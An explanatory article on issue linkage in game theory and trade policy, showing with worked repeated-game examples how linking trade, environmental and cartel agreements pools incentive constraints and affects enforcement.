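# Issue linkage: using one agreement to enforce another

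## What does it mean to link two agreements?

Issue linkage means making cooperation on one issue conditional on conduct in another. Suppose two neighbouring countries have one agreement to keep tariffs low and another to limit what each discharges into a shared river. If the agreements are separate, a country that exceeds its discharge limit puts only the river agreement at risk. Linking them means that it could also lose access to its neighbour's market. Governments have tied trade to labour rights, intellectual property and environmental standards. Economists apply much the same analysis to firms that compete with each other in several markets.

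Whether the added threat helps depends on how firmly each agreement would have held alone, so we start with a single, unlinked agreement.

### Why agreements must be self-enforcing

A company can sue a supplier that breaks a contract, and a court can seize the supplier's assets. Governments have no such recourse against one another. International tribunals exist, but Conconi (2018) notes in *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues*, a survey of the economic literature, that no authority above the states has its own power to enforce what they sign. Firms that secretly agree to keep prices high can't take a cheat to court either, because competition law forbids the agreement. Both kinds of agreement last only if they are self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps the agreement because it would lose more than it would gain by breaking it.

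The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two parties each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Spagnolo (2001), in *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation*, finds this structure in many policy problems, from protectionist tariffs to defence. The payoffs below come from a laboratory experiment at the University of Lausanne, described in *Multigame contact and cooperation* (Montez, Laferrière and colleagues, 2021). Each entry is one party's payoff for one period, in points that the experimenters exchanged for Swiss francs. The points could equally represent the value a government puts on a year of low tariffs.

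| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 135 | 45 |
| **Defect** | 216 | 60 |

Each party gets more by defecting, whatever its partner does. It gets 216 instead of 135 if the partner cooperates, and 60 instead of 45 if the partner defects. If both parties reason this way, they both defect and get 60 each, though they could have had 135 each by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other would also be slightly worse than steady cooperation, because 216 and 45 average 130.5.

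### When a single agreement holds

Repetition changes the parties' incentives, because each can make its future cooperation depend on whether the other cooperates now. The simplest way is a strategy called grim trigger, in which a party cooperates until the first breach and defects forever after. The threat is credible because a party that expects its partner to defect does better by defecting too. A party can also guarantee itself at least 60 a period by always defecting, so no punishment in this game is more severe than grim trigger, and if it cannot sustain the agreement, no milder punishment can.

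How much future losses count depends on the discount factor, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a party puts on the next period's payoff relative to this period's. With a δ of 0.5, 100 points next period are worth 50 now, and 100 points the period after that are worth 25. The discount factor can stand for patience or for the chance that there will be a next period. Montez and colleagues used it in the second sense: after three guaranteed periods, a computer continued the game each time with probability δ. The uncertainty matters because if both sides knew which period was the last, neither would have anything to lose by cheating in it. Neither would then have a reason to hold back in the period before, and the same reasoning would rule out cooperation in every earlier period.

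Now take a party whose partner is playing grim trigger. By cheating, it gets 216 instead of 135, a gain of 81, once. In every later period it gets 60 instead of 135, a loss of 75. The weights on those later periods are δ, δ², δ³ and so on, which add up to δ/(1 − δ). The agreement can therefore hold if

81 ≤ 75 × δ/(1 − δ).

This is the incentive constraint, which requires the immediate gain from cheating to be no larger than the value of the future cooperation lost. Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 81 − 81δ ≤ 75δ, so δ ≥ 81/156, or about 0.52.

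At δ = 0.5 the weights on the future add up to exactly 1, so the loss from punishment is 75. The gain from cheating is 81, which exceeds the loss by 6 points. Equivalently, permanent cooperation is worth 270 in total and cheating is worth 276. The agreement therefore fails, even though mutual cooperation would make each party 75 points better off in every period.

Spagnolo calls this margin, the loss from punishment minus the gain from cheating, "slack enforcing power", or slack. In this example slack is −6 at δ = 0.5. At δ = 0.6 the loss from punishment rises to 112.5 and slack to 31.5, and at δ = 0.9 slack is 594. An agreement with that much slack would hold with far less, so most of the threat behind it is unused. Linkage applies the unused part to another agreement by pooling the two incentive constraints into one.

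Meeting the constraint makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Permanent defection by both sides remains a stable outcome at every δ, and a party that doubts its partner needs a longer expected future before it risks cooperating. In the online appendix to their experiment, published in 2024, the same four economists (Laferrière, Montez and colleagues) give a second, higher threshold of 0.56 for this game. At that level, cooperating becomes the better choice for a party that thinks its partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or to defect throughout.

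### Three forms of linkage

The usual classification comes from Giovanni Maggi's chapter "Issue Linkage" in the 2016 *Handbook of Commercial Policy*, which Conconi summarises.

Enforcement linkage means punishing a breach of one agreement by withdrawing cooperation under another. For example, the European Union grants many developing countries lower tariffs and, as Conconi described the scheme in 2018, can withdraw them from a country that violates the International Labour Organization's conventions on forced labour. The tariffs need not be related to forced labour, as long as the country wants to keep them low. The EU grants these lower tariffs unilaterally, whereas in most of the theory both sides can cheat and both can punish.

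In negotiation linkage, the parties bargain over two issues as one package. Governments did this in the Uruguay Round, the trade talks that created the World Trade Organization. They decided at the outset that members would have to accept most of the agreements as a whole, so a country that wanted the tariff cuts also had to accept the rules on intellectual property and investment. *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-In in Multilateral Negotiations* (Conconi and Perroni, 2001) calls such a compulsory rule a tie-in, to distinguish it from a package the parties choose to put together.

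Participation linkage means rewarding or penalising outsiders on one issue to make them join an agreement on another. The EU scheme also does this in part, by offering extra tariff preferences to vulnerable countries that have ratified certain conventions on human rights, labour and the environment and accept monitoring.

One treaty can combine all three kinds of linkage, but each addresses a different failure. Negotiation linkage helps when the parties cannot find terms that all of them will sign. Participation linkage helps when a country would rather stay out and benefit from others' restraint. Enforcement linkage deals with cheating by signatories. As Vaaßen (2022) explains in a master's dissertation, *The scope of international agreements*, theorists therefore study negotiation with bargaining games, participation with models of coalition formation, and enforcement with repeated games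 like the one above. Enforcement is the most basic of these problems, because balanced terms and wide participation achieve little if the members then cheat.

### How linkage differs from cash and from coercion

When one party gains too little from an agreement, Conconi observes, cash payments could in principle make up for a shortage of concessions to exchange, but governments rarely use them. A lump sum for signing also doesn't help with enforcement, because it leaves the incentive constraint unchanged: a party that received 1,000 points up front would still, at δ = 0.5, gain 81 by cheating and lose 75. Instalments that stop after a breach work better because they add to what the recipient would lose, and 6 points a period would be just enough. But the payer then gets 129 from cooperation instead of 135, so its own loss from a breakdown falls from 75 to 69. If both parties start in the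 same position, payments therefore only shift the shortfall from one to the other.

Tollison and Willett's *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* (1979) gave the classic rationale for linkage, which is that it can substitute for side payments. An agreement may benefit two countries overall but leave one of them worse off. If the winner will not pay compensation, a second agreement that favors the loser can make up for the loss. Vaaßen notes that Tollison and Willett also recognized that linked agreements become hard to arrange when there are many countries, or many interests within each country. Carraro and Marchiori's *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (2004) counts Tollison and Willett, along with James Sebenius, among the pioneers of the idea and points to the same worry about transaction costs. Horn and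 Mavroidis later illustrated the problem with an example, recounted by Vaaßen, in which two separate agreements each involve four possible combinations of strategies, but a joint agreement involves sixteen.

Tollison and Willett thought that most well-publicised linkage proposals came from countries trying to extend a strong bargaining position in one area to others, rather than from mutual benefit. That is closer to coercion. Anesi and Facchini, in *Coercive trade policy*, define trade coercion as a demand that one government makes of another under threat of retaliatory sanctions. A one-off sanction of this kind needs no existing agreement on either issue, and the target may get nothing for complying except relief from the threat. By contrast, enforcement linkage in the models starts from two areas of cooperation that both sides value. Each party knows beforehand what it would lose by a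 breach, and each expects to go on dealing with the other.

Not everyone separates sanctions from issue linkage. Lacy and Niou (2004), in *A Theory of Economic Sanctions and Issue Linkage*, treat sanctions as a game of issue linkage, and some cases look like either. When the EU withdraws tariff preferences over forced labour, whether to call it a sanction or linkage depends largely on whether one sees the preferences as half of a bargain or as a gift with conditions.

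### From bargaining to enforcement

In *Why Collaborate?* (1980), the political scientist Ernst Haas examined why governments come to see two issues as connected in the first place. His explanation relied heavily on knowledge. As governments learn more and revise their objectives, they redraw the boundaries between issues and begin to link them. For instance, evidence that farm runoff is ruining a fishery downstream gives officials who had dealt with agriculture and fishing separately a reason to negotiate over both.

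Horstmann, Markusen and Robles, cited by Conconi and Perroni, later modelled when countries gain from negotiating two issues together. Their model is based on "comparative interest", named by analogy with comparative advantage in trade, which means that each country cares relatively more about a different issue. In a simple case, two countries prefer different prizes, and each values its favourite at 2 and the other at 1. If they bargain over the prizes separately, they split each one equally, and each country gets 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. If they bargain over both at once, each can take all of its favourite and get 2.

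Both countries can gain from a package that links two issues, even when one issue on its own could only hurt one of them. But a country that faces a very large loss on an issue does better to keep it out of the package, because its refusal to settle is credible in separate talks. A country may also prefer to settle its favourite issue first and leave the other for later. Its partner then has the stronger interest in linking them.

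In this model, however, the parties carry out each bargain as soon as they reach it, and Conconi and Perroni also treat agreements as binding. Assuming compliance is reasonable when parties are dividing a prize, but less so when they promise to keep tariffs low or a river clean year after year, because a party can sign on excellent terms and still gain by cheating.

The theory of enforcement linkage came from a different field, the study of cartels. Conconi traces it to Bernheim and Whinston (1990) and to earlier work by Spagnolo, who examined whether firms that collude in several markets can sustain higher profits. Lohmann's *Linkage Politics* (1997) extended the repeated prisoner's dilemma to include punishment across issues, punishment by third parties, and links between domestic and international bargains, so that a defection at home could end cooperation abroad. The hope behind this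 work is that two parties who fall 6 points short of the incentive needed to enforce one agreement may have far more than 6 to spare on another, but linking the two also allows a breakdown in either one to spread.

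## How can one agreement help enforce another?

Suppose the two parties who fall 6 points short at δ = 0.5 also have a second agreement, with the same payoffs except that cheating on a cooperative partner earns 144 instead of 216. Montez and colleagues paired these two games in their experiment, calling the original hard and the new one easy because cheating is much less tempting in the second. A party that breaks the easy agreement gains only 9 points and, under grim trigger, loses 75 in every later period. The easy agreement can therefore hold if 9 ≤ 75 × δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 9/84 (about 0.11).

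At δ = 0.5, the loss from punishment is 75 in each agreement. That leaves 66 points of slack in the easy agreement, while the hard one is 6 points short. If the parties treat the two separately, they keep the easy agreement and break the hard one, and the 66 points of slack go unused.

### Pooling two constraints

*Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) shows how the same two parties can use that slack. The paper is about collusion between firms, but its argument applies to any pair of repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

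Each party now cooperates in both agreements until either is breached, then defects in both permanently. This threat is credible for the same reason as grim trigger in a single agreement.

A party that considers cheating now has three options. It can break the hard agreement and gain 81, break the easy one and gain 9, or break both at once and gain 90. The punishment is the same in each case, a loss of 75 in each agreement, or 150 in every later period. Anyone who is going to cheat at all will therefore cheat on both, and a threat large enough to deter that also deters the two smaller breaches. That leaves a single constraint:

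81 + 9 ≤ (75 + 75) × δ/(1 − δ).

| | Gain from cheating | Loss from punishment at δ = 0.5 | Slack at δ = 0.5 | Lowest δ at which it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard agreement alone** | 81 | 75 | −6 | 0.52 |
| **Easy agreement alone** | 9 | 75 | 66 | 0.11 |
| **Both, linked** | 90 | 150 | 60 | 0.38 |

The slack of the linked pair is the sum of the separate slacks, and the pair's threshold is 90/240, or 0.375. Between 0.375 and 0.52, linking secures a hard agreement that would otherwise fail. Above 0.52, the parties don't need the link. Below 0.375, the link doesn't work, and the parties can lose an easy agreement that they could have kept without it.

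Linking the agreements transfers no points between the parties. While both hold, each party gets 135 from each agreement, the same as if it could trust its partner. Linkage changes only the expected response to a breach. At δ = 0.5, the hard agreement cannot survive without the easy one, so a breach of the easy agreement ends both without any planning. But the parties would have to choose to abandon the easy agreement after a breach of the hard one, because the easy one could continue alone.

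The easy agreement also has to be large enough to make up the other's shortfall. If every payoff in it were a tenth as big, it would have 6.6 points of slack at δ = 0.5, just above the 6 needed. At a twelfth of the size, it would have 5.5, too little to sustain the pair.

### When linking adds nothing

The threshold is 81/156 for the hard agreement and 9/84 for the easy one. Adding the numerators and the denominators gives the pooled threshold, 90/240. A fraction formed this way always lies between the original two, so linking two agreements with the same threshold leaves it unchanged. Two copies of the hard agreement, for example, have a gain of 162 and a loss of 150 per period, so their threshold is 162/312, which is again 0.52, and it would be the same with ten copies.

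Bernheim and Whinston showed that contact in many markets does not help firms collude if the firms and markets are identical and production has constant returns to scale. They called this the "irrelevance result". With constant returns, a firm's costs in one market don't depend on how much it sells in another, so cheating in two markets brings exactly twice the gain of cheating in one. If unit costs rose with total output, cheating in the second market would add less gain than cheating in the first.

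The irrelevance result also covers some agreements of different sizes. Folmer and von Mouche (2007), in *Linking of Repeated Games*, prove a version for any number of parties and issues. If every party's payoffs in each game are a fixed multiple of its payoffs in the first game, linking the games does not let the parties reach any outcome they could not reach by playing them separately. A trade agreement worth ten times as much as a fishing agreement does not help enforce it if the temptation to break the trade agreement is also ten times as large. For linking to help, the ratio of temptation to loss must differ between the agreements.

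This reasoning assumes that a party adds up its points. In practice, an extra gain often matters less to a party that is already doing well. Spagnolo (1999) shows in *On Interdependent Supergames* that when firms value extra profit less as their profits rise, competing with each other in several markets always makes collusion easier. It may even make collusion possible in every market when it would otherwise have been possible in none.

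Suppose a party values each period at the square root of its total points in that period, and has two copies of the hard agreement. If each is with a different partner, the party needs a δ of at least 0.48 to keep them. If both are with the same partner and the threat is linked, 0.44 is enough. At δ = 0.46, then, the agreements hold only if they are linked. Linking helps because cheating on the second agreement adds less value than cheating on the first, since the party's total for the period is already high, while losing the second agreement hurts more than losing the first.

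Montez and colleagues doubt that this matters for the sums used in a laboratory. Someone playing for a few dozen francs values the last one about as much as the first, so the value of each extra franc would have to fall implausibly fast to move the threshold much. The effect is more plausible where the stakes are a large part of what a party has.

### Fast and slow responses

Two agreements can also differ in how quickly a party can respond to a breach. Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, gives an example with two firms that sell the same product. Each earns 1 per period when they share a market at a high price. A firm that slightly undercuts its rival takes all the customers and earns almost 2, but a price war then leaves both with nothing.

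If the rival can respond in the next period, a firm that cheats gains 1 once and loses 1 in every later period, so collusion requires δ ≥ 0.5. In the second market, Thomas replaces δ with δ². One way to read this is that firms there can change their prices only every second period, so a firm that cheats gains 1 in each of two periods, worth 1 + δ, before the losses begin. The condition becomes δ² ≥ 0.5, or δ ≥ 0.707.

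Adding the two constraints gives δ + δ² ≥ 1, which holds for δ ≥ 0.618. At δ = 0.65, the fast market's surplus of 0.86 more than covers the slow market's shortfall of 0.44. A government may be in a similar position if its neighbour overfishes a shared stock. Its own fleet may need a season to respond, but the government can raise a tariff within weeks.

### Crossed interests

Pooling adds up each party's own constraints across issues, but it cannot transfer slack from one party to another. This made no difference in the examples so far because the two parties were in the same position. Suppose instead that firm A has 5 to spare in one market and is 3 short in the other. If firm B is 3 short in the first market and has 5 to spare in the second, linking leaves each firm with 2 to spare. If B is short in both markets, linking does not help B, however much slack A has.

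Bernheim and Whinston called such a case "symmetric advantage", where each firm has lower costs in a different market. In *Estimating the Strategic Effect of Multi-Market Contact*, Eizenberg, Shilian and Blanga (2023) find that a similar pattern drives the effect of linkage in their model. In one market, firm A can sustain higher prices than firm B without being tempted to cheat, and in the other market the reverse is true. Their simulations suggest that demand, as well as costs, could produce this pattern if each firm has the more popular brand in a different market, though they describe that part of their analysis as exploratory.

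In the extreme case, each issue requires a sacrifice from only one side. Suppose that abating pollution costs country A 4 per period and is worth 10 to its neighbour B, while opening its market to imports costs B 4 and is worth 10 to A. A pollution agreement alone fails at every δ, because A would lose 4 in every period and receive nothing, so it has nothing to lose by stopping. A trade agreement alone fails for the same reason, since B would bear all of its cost.

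If each country makes its concession conditional on the other's, both get 10 − 4 = 6 per period. A country that cheats saves 4 once and loses 6 in every later period, so the pair can hold if

4 ≤ 6 × δ/(1 − δ),

which gives δ ≥ 0.4. At δ = 0.5, A's slack on pollution is −8, because stopping saves it 4 now and another 4 in discounted future costs. Its slack on trade is 10, the value of the market access it would lose. The sum is 2, and B has the same sum with the issues reversed. Linkage does more here than in the earlier examples, where one sound agreement supported a weak one, because neither of these two agreements could exist without the other.

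B could instead pay A cash for the abatement, in instalments that stop after a breach. But if B pays 6, A gains only 6, whereas if B opens its market, B loses 4 and A gains 10. If the payment is small, A is tempted to pollute, and if it is large, B is tempted not to pay. Even with the best compromise, a payment of about 6.3 per period, cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.63. The countries can therefore cooperate with much less patience if they trade concessions that benefit the receiver more than they hurt the giver.

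Carraro and Marchiori credit Folmer and others (1993) and Cesar and de Zeeuw (1996) with bringing this idea into the economics of environmental treaties, the latter in *Issue linkage in global environmental problems*. Both groups wanted to solve the problem that some countries gain from cooperating on one issue while others gain from cooperating on another.

Folmer and von Mouche later explained why linking issues leaves more room for agreement. When parties negotiate issues separately, each has to do at least as well on every issue as it could without the other's cooperation. When they link the issues, only each party's total has to be that high. In one of their examples, the first party gets 2 and the second gets 1 if both cooperate in the first game. If only the second party cooperates, the first gets 5 and the second loses 1. The second game is the same with the roles reversed, and either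 party can guarantee itself 0 in each game.

Mutual cooperation in both games gives each party a total of 3. Mixing different outcomes within each game could raise this to at most 3.5 each, because neither party would accept an average below 0 in either game. With linkage, each party can give way in the game where it loses only 1 by doing so and collect 5 in the other, for a total of 4. A party that withdraws its concession gains 1 immediately but loses 4 in every later period, so a δ of only 0.2 is enough to enforce the arrangement.

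*The importance of structure in linking games* (Just and Netanyahu, 2000) compared linked with separate play for pairs of two-party games and found that linking often adds little. If the two games are similar in structure, linking mainly adds outcomes that favour one party far more than full cooperation does. Those outcomes are useful only when full cooperation would divide the gains too unevenly for one side to accept. The paper was motivated by water negotiations between Israelis and Palestinians, in which joint projects seemed likely to benefit the Israelis much more. A second issue could correct the imbalance if it favoured the Palestinians by a similar amount.

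Linkage can work even when the countries' interests are only partly reversed. Kroeze-Gil, in *International Environmental Problems, Issue Linkage and the European Union*, developed models for this case, which she calls "imperfectly reversed interests". In the pollution example, each country keeps to the deal if δ is at least the cost of its own concession divided by the value of the one it receives, which was 4/10 for both. If market access were worth only 5 to A, A's threshold would rise to 4/5, or 0.8, while B's would stay at 0.4. The deal would then need δ ≥ 0.8, because it fails if either country prefers to cheat.

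### Dealing with the hard issue first

In most of these calculations the parties act on both issues at once, so a party can cheat on both and collect both gains before anyone reacts. Taking the issues in turn prevents this. Montez and colleagues analysed a version of their two games in which, in every period, the parties play the hard game first, see the result, and then play the easy one.

A party that cheats in the hard game gains 81. Its partner sees this and defects in the easy game in the same period, so the cheater gets 60 there instead of 135. This leaves a net gain of only 6, against a loss of 150 in every later period, so δ ≥ 6/156, or about 0.04, is enough to deter it. The party gains more, 9, if it cooperates in the hard game and then cheats in the easy one, when its partner cannot respond until the next period. It again loses 150 in every later period, so deterring this requires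 δ ≥ 9/159, or about 0.06. This is the threshold for the two games together.

The figure is even lower than the 0.11 that the easy agreement needs alone. Once the hard agreement is secure, a party that cheats on the easy agreement risks the gains from both, so the two agreements support each other.

The order of the games makes a large difference. If the easy game came first, a party could cooperate in it, gain 81 points by cheating in the hard game, and face no punishment until the next period. The threshold would be 81/231, or 0.35, only slightly better than the 0.38 for playing both at once. The hard game should come first, so that the partner can still respond to cheating by withholding cooperation in the easy game.

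Acting in sequence also helps parties who doubt each other. Laferrière and colleagues calculate a higher threshold for such parties. It is 0.56 for the hard game alone, but falls to 0.44 when the two games are linked and to 0.12 when they are also played in sequence.

To get this benefit, each party has to learn what happened on the first issue before it acts on the second. For example, a government could inspect its neighbour's discharges every spring before renewing the year's tariff cuts. If the inspectors reported after the tariff cuts had taken effect, the neighbour could again profit from both breaches before facing any response.

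## Does linkage add enforcement or only move it between issues?

In most of the examples so far, an agreement either held or failed, so the parties could use its slack elsewhere without weakening it. But tariffs and pollution limits come in degrees. Two countries can keep cutting tariffs until any further cut would make cheating worthwhile, and by then they have no slack left. If they now link tariffs to pollution, the extra enforcement for the pollution agreement can't come from slack in the tariff agreement.

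In *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies* (working paper 2002, journal version 2005), Limão asked whether the enforcement that linkage gives an environmental agreement must be taken from the trade agreement. In the model, two identical countries each set a tariff on imports and a tax on polluting production. Without an agreement, both set their tariffs too high, because foreign exporters bear part of the cost, and their pollution taxes too low, because part of the damage falls across the border.

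### Independent issues

The answer depends on whether a government's choice on one issue changes what it gains from its choice on the other. If it doesn't, as in Limão's example of a tariff on cars and a rule on whaling, the two policies are independent, and linkage only adds the two incentive constraints together.

In a simplified example, two countries each choose how far to cooperate on each issue, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (the level that is best for the two together). Cooperating at level x costs a country 100x² a year and gives its partner a benefit of 200x a year. If both cooperate fully, each gets 200 − 100 = 100 a year from that issue.

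A country that cheats saves its own cost of 100x². With δ = 0.5 and a partner that responds the next year, full cooperation on tariffs is just sustainable, since the gain from cheating and the loss from punishment are both 100. If the partner needs an extra year to respond on pollution, a country that cheats saves its cost for two years before punishment begins. The countries can then sustain cooperation on pollution only up to level 0.5, where their agreement is worth 75 a year to each.

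Now the countries link the two agreements and let tariffs rise a little, to a cooperation level of 0.9. The trade agreement is still worth 99, but the gain from cheating on it falls from 100 to 81, which leaves 18 points of slack. This lets them raise cooperation on pollution from 0.5 to 0.64, where the pollution agreement is worth 87. Each country gives up 1 point on trade and gains 12 on pollution. The exchange is so favourable because the last tariff cuts add almost nothing to the benefits of trade but still add to the temptation to cheat. The best package sets cooperation at about 0.81 on tariffs and 0.72 on pollution, and is worth 188 in total, compared with 175 without linkage.

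Limão calls this a reallocation of enforcement. Both governments gain from it, but tariffs are higher than before. If pollution were the easier issue to enforce, linkage would instead lower tariffs and weaken pollution control. Limão thinks tariffs are usually easier to enforce, because countries can withhold tariff cuts from an outsider but can't stop that outsider from benefiting when they reduce greenhouse gases.

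The trade-off disappears if governments are patient enough. In the example, the linked countries can cooperate fully on both issues once δ reaches 0.62. Limão assumes that real governments are less patient than this, since we don't see full cooperation in either trade or environmental policy. The trade-off also disappears when neither agreement could exist alone, as with the crossed interests that Cesar and de Zeeuw studied. But Limão doubts that this fits trade, where countries can almost certainly sustain some cooperation without linkage.

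### Who pays for the reallocation

People who buy imported goods lose when enforcement moves from trade to the environment, because the higher tariff and the higher pollution tax both raise the price they pay. A government could compensate them out of the overall gain, but Limão points out that the necessary transfers are often unavailable. Linkage can then fail politically even though it would raise national welfare as the government measures it.

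This matters most when a legislature or the public has to approve the change. The US Congress, for example, has voted on whether the president's authority to negotiate trade agreements should extend to environmental and labour issues. If most voters gain only when tariffs fall and pollution taxes rise, they will reject a link that only moves enforcement between issues. Any cost of switching makes approval harder. Very patient countries have little to gain from linkage because they can already cooperate almost fully, and very impatient ones can't cooperate much with or without it.

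Limão's result gives some support to critics who fear that the World Trade Organization (WTO) would accept higher tariffs in exchange for progress on other issues. The WTO mostly avoids retaliation across unrelated issues, which Limão considers sensible if the WTO's main purpose is to free trade. The exception is intellectual property, where countries can be allowed to restrict trade in response to intellectual property violations, or the reverse. Ecuador, for example, won permission to ignore its intellectual property obligations towards the European Union in response to the EU's policy on banana imports.

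### When linkage adds enforcement

Many issues that governments consider linking to trade are not independent of it. For example, a tariff on cars and a carbon standard for car makers both affect car prices and domestic car production. The table gives made-up payoffs for a government deciding whether to cheat on two such agreements while its partner keeps to both.

| | High pollution tax (as agreed) | Low pollution tax |
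|---|---|---|
| **Low tariff (as agreed)** | 100 | 108 |
| **High tariff** | 110 | 113 |

Suppose a government gains 10 from raising its tariff alone and 8 from cutting its pollution tax alone. It would gain 18 from doing both if the policies were independent, but here it gains only 13. Suppose that in each later period it would lose 10 if cooperation broke down on tariffs, 8 if it broke down on pollution taxes, and 20 if it broke down on both.

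At δ = 0.5, each agreement alone just holds and has no slack. The linked pair has 20 − 13 = 7. Linkage has created enforcement, and the countries can use it to cut tariffs and raise pollution taxes at the same time. Writing G for the gain from cheating and L for the loss from punishment, Limão shows that this is possible whenever

G(both) ≤ G(tariff) + G(tax) and L(both) ≥ L(tariff) + L(tax),

with at least one of the two inequalities strict. Here 13 is less than 18, and 20 is more than 18.

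Whether real policies satisfy these conditions depends on how they interact. A higher tariff leads domestic producers to expand. A pollution tax then raises more revenue and curbs more pollution, so a government that has already raised its tariff has less to gain from cutting the tax. But the tax also costs producers more when they produce more. If the government gives enough extra weight to the profits of industries that compete with imports, this effect dominates, and the government gains more from cheating on both policies together than the sum of its gains from cheating on each alone. Limão therefore requires that import lobbies not be too powerful.

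When a partner punishes the home country by raising its tariff, the partner's own polluting industry expands. If the pollution crosses the border and each extra tonne does more harm than the last, a cut in the partner's pollution tax then hurts the home country more than it would have without the tariff. The tariff's effect on export prices works in the opposite direction. A higher pollution tax in the partner country would help the home country export more, but those exports are worth less once the tariff has pushed down their price. The tariff therefore makes the tax cut more harmful only if the pollution crosses the border and the home government cares enough about the damage to outweigh the effect on exports.

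Limão concludes that linkage is unlikely to create enforcement for poor countries if they give little weight to the damage. The damage can be non-physical, such as distress at child labour abroad. One would have to study each pair of policies to find out whether it qualifies. Even if it does, governments may give up some cooperation on one issue if the other is much harder to enforce.

### Two meanings of "complements"

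Limão calls the two policies in the table strategic complements, because a higher tariff makes a higher pollution tax more attractive. The government loses 8 by keeping the tax high when its tariff is low, but only 3 when its tariff is high.

Spagnolo's 2001 paper on how many issues one agreement should cover seems to reach the opposite conclusion, but it compares payoffs rather than policies. It finds that linkage only reallocates slack when issues are separable and adds enforcement when they are substitutes, while complements are the difficult case. Two issues are substitutes in this sense if a government that does well on one cares less about an extra gain on the other. The table fits that description too, because cutting the pollution tax gains 8 for a government that has kept its tariff low and only 3 for one that has already raised it.

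The two labels differ because a country that cheats moves the policies in opposite directions, raising the tariff and lowering the tax. If cheating meant raising both, complementary policies would make joint cheating more tempting, and the two uses of the word would agree. In both papers, linkage adds enforcement when a country gains less from cheating on everything at once than the sum of what it would gain from cheating on each issue separately.

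According to Limão, the models differ more fundamentally in how the issues interact. In Spagnolo's model, each issue produces a separate payoff, and the issues interact only through the value the government puts on the combination. The effects can't be separated in Limão's model, because a tariff changes how much a country produces and therefore how much it pollutes.

### Why identical games can help each other

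Spagnolo's analysis of issues as substitutes explains the earlier finding that linking two copies of the same game can help if the parties have strictly concave objectives, meaning that extra gains matter less to a party that is already doing well. In *Essays on Managerial Incentives and Product-Market Competition*, Spagnolo (1999) works through a case in which a firm values each period's profit at the logarithm of 1 plus that profit.

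Suppose the firm earns 1 in each of two identical markets while it colludes, 2 in a market where it undercuts its rival, and nothing in a price war. The two inequalities then hold even though the markets don't differ:

| | Total profit | Change in value |
|---|---|---|
| **Collude in both markets** | 2 | – |
| **Cheat in one** | 3 | +0.29 |
| **Cheat in both** | 4 | +0.51 |
| **Price war in one** | 1 | −0.41 |
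| **Price war in both** | 0 | −1.10 |

The firm can therefore collude at δ = 0.32 if the markets are linked, but needs 0.42 if it faces a different rival in each and they punish it separately. A firm active in only one of these markets would need 0.37, so between 0.32 and 0.37 linked firms can collude in both markets although they could not collude even in one without the link. Spagnolo suggests thinking of linkage as removing insurance. When the firm faces a different rival in the second market, its income there insures it against a price war in the first, which makes the threat of a price war less effective.

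How far this applies depends on whether decision-makers have such preferences. Spagnolo cites evidence that managers shift profits between years to keep them smooth, and suggests several reasons, including that their bonuses are often capped and that they can lose their jobs after a run of bad results. The argument extends to any repeated dealings in which success on one issue makes gains on the other less valuable. A government with such preferences over car tariffs and whaling would not treat them as independent, so linking them could add enforcement.

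### Complements and delegation

If the issues in Spagnolo's model are complements, success on one makes success on the other more valuable, so cheating on both is especially tempting. The abstract of Spagnolo's 1996 paper, *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, described linkage as reducing enforcement in this case. The 2001 revision corrects this. A government can break two separate agreements at the same time, so the agreements have to deter joint cheating whether or not they are linked.

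Linkage does harm only if it hinders the better solution of giving each issue to a different agency. Suppose that a government gains 10 by cheating on either issue alone and 26 by cheating on both, and that it loses 12 per period if cooperation breaks down on either issue alone and 20 if it breaks down on both. At δ = 0.5, a government that controls both issues will cheat on both, because the gain of 26 exceeds the loss of 20. If two independent agencies each control one issue and can't coordinate a breach, each compares a gain of 10 with a loss of 12, and both agreements hold.

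A link that required the government to take back control of both issues would therefore destroy two working agreements. But if the agencies can remain independent while their foreign partners punish any breach on both issues, each agency compares 10 with 20, and cooperation is more secure than with delegation alone. Spagnolo finds that linkage may harm cooperation only if it makes delegation impossible, delegation would credibly prevent joint cheating, and pooling gains little because the issues have similar amounts of slack.

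Delegation works only if the government can't easily reverse it. In Spagnolo's model, a law that requires parliament to debate and approve any change is enough. Conconi (2001), in *Conditionality, Separation, and Open Rules in Multilateral Institutions*, is more sceptical because governments rarely delegate international economic policy and are often tempted to take back control once an agency's decisions become inconvenient.

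### Two tools for one problem

A domestic policy can be a disguised trade policy. For example, a government that has promised to cut its tariff might subsidise the same industry instead, which also keeps imports out. Josh Ederington found that this is not necessarily a strong reason to link trade and domestic policies.

In Ederington's first model, which Limão summarises, the only problem is that each country uses its market power to push down the price of its imports. Each has two tools for doing so, a tariff and a production tax. Linking them can produce the same outcome as enforcing them separately, because the tariff is the more effective tool for dealing with this problem.

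Ederington later added cross-border damage to the analysis. If governments can use only policies that affect their import industries, full cooperation requires the same patience with or without linkage. If they can use only policies that affect their export industries, it requires more patience when agreements are enforced separately. Limão's analysis also covers countries that can never reach full cooperation, which have the most reason to consider linkage.

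### Forbidding single-issue deals

Carraro and Marchiori observe that linkage may persuade more countries to help provide a public good, such as a stable climate, while reducing the number that cooperate on the issue used as the incentive.

Conconi and Perroni studied a strict form of issue linkage, a tie-in rule that forbids countries from signing a deal on one issue alone. Their model has three identical countries that trade with one another and suffer equally from global pollution. Agreements in the model are binding, so the only question is whether a country will stay in a global deal on both issues.

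In one of their examples, imports make up 63 per cent of demand for traded goods. Each country gets 722 from the global deal (in thousandths of the model's unit of welfare). Without the tie-in rule, one country can leave the pollution agreement, keep free trade and get 742. The other two fall to 697, but every response open to them would leave them even worse off, so the global deal collapses. Under the rule, the country would also have to give up its trade agreement and would get only 642, so it stays.

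The rule has the opposite effect in another example, where imports are only 10 per cent of demand. Each country gets 907 from the global deal. Under the rule, a country that leaves gets 923, because it loses little from trade and still benefits from its neighbours' pollution limits. The neighbours keep cooperating on both issues because they get 866 each if they do and 863 if they abandon both.

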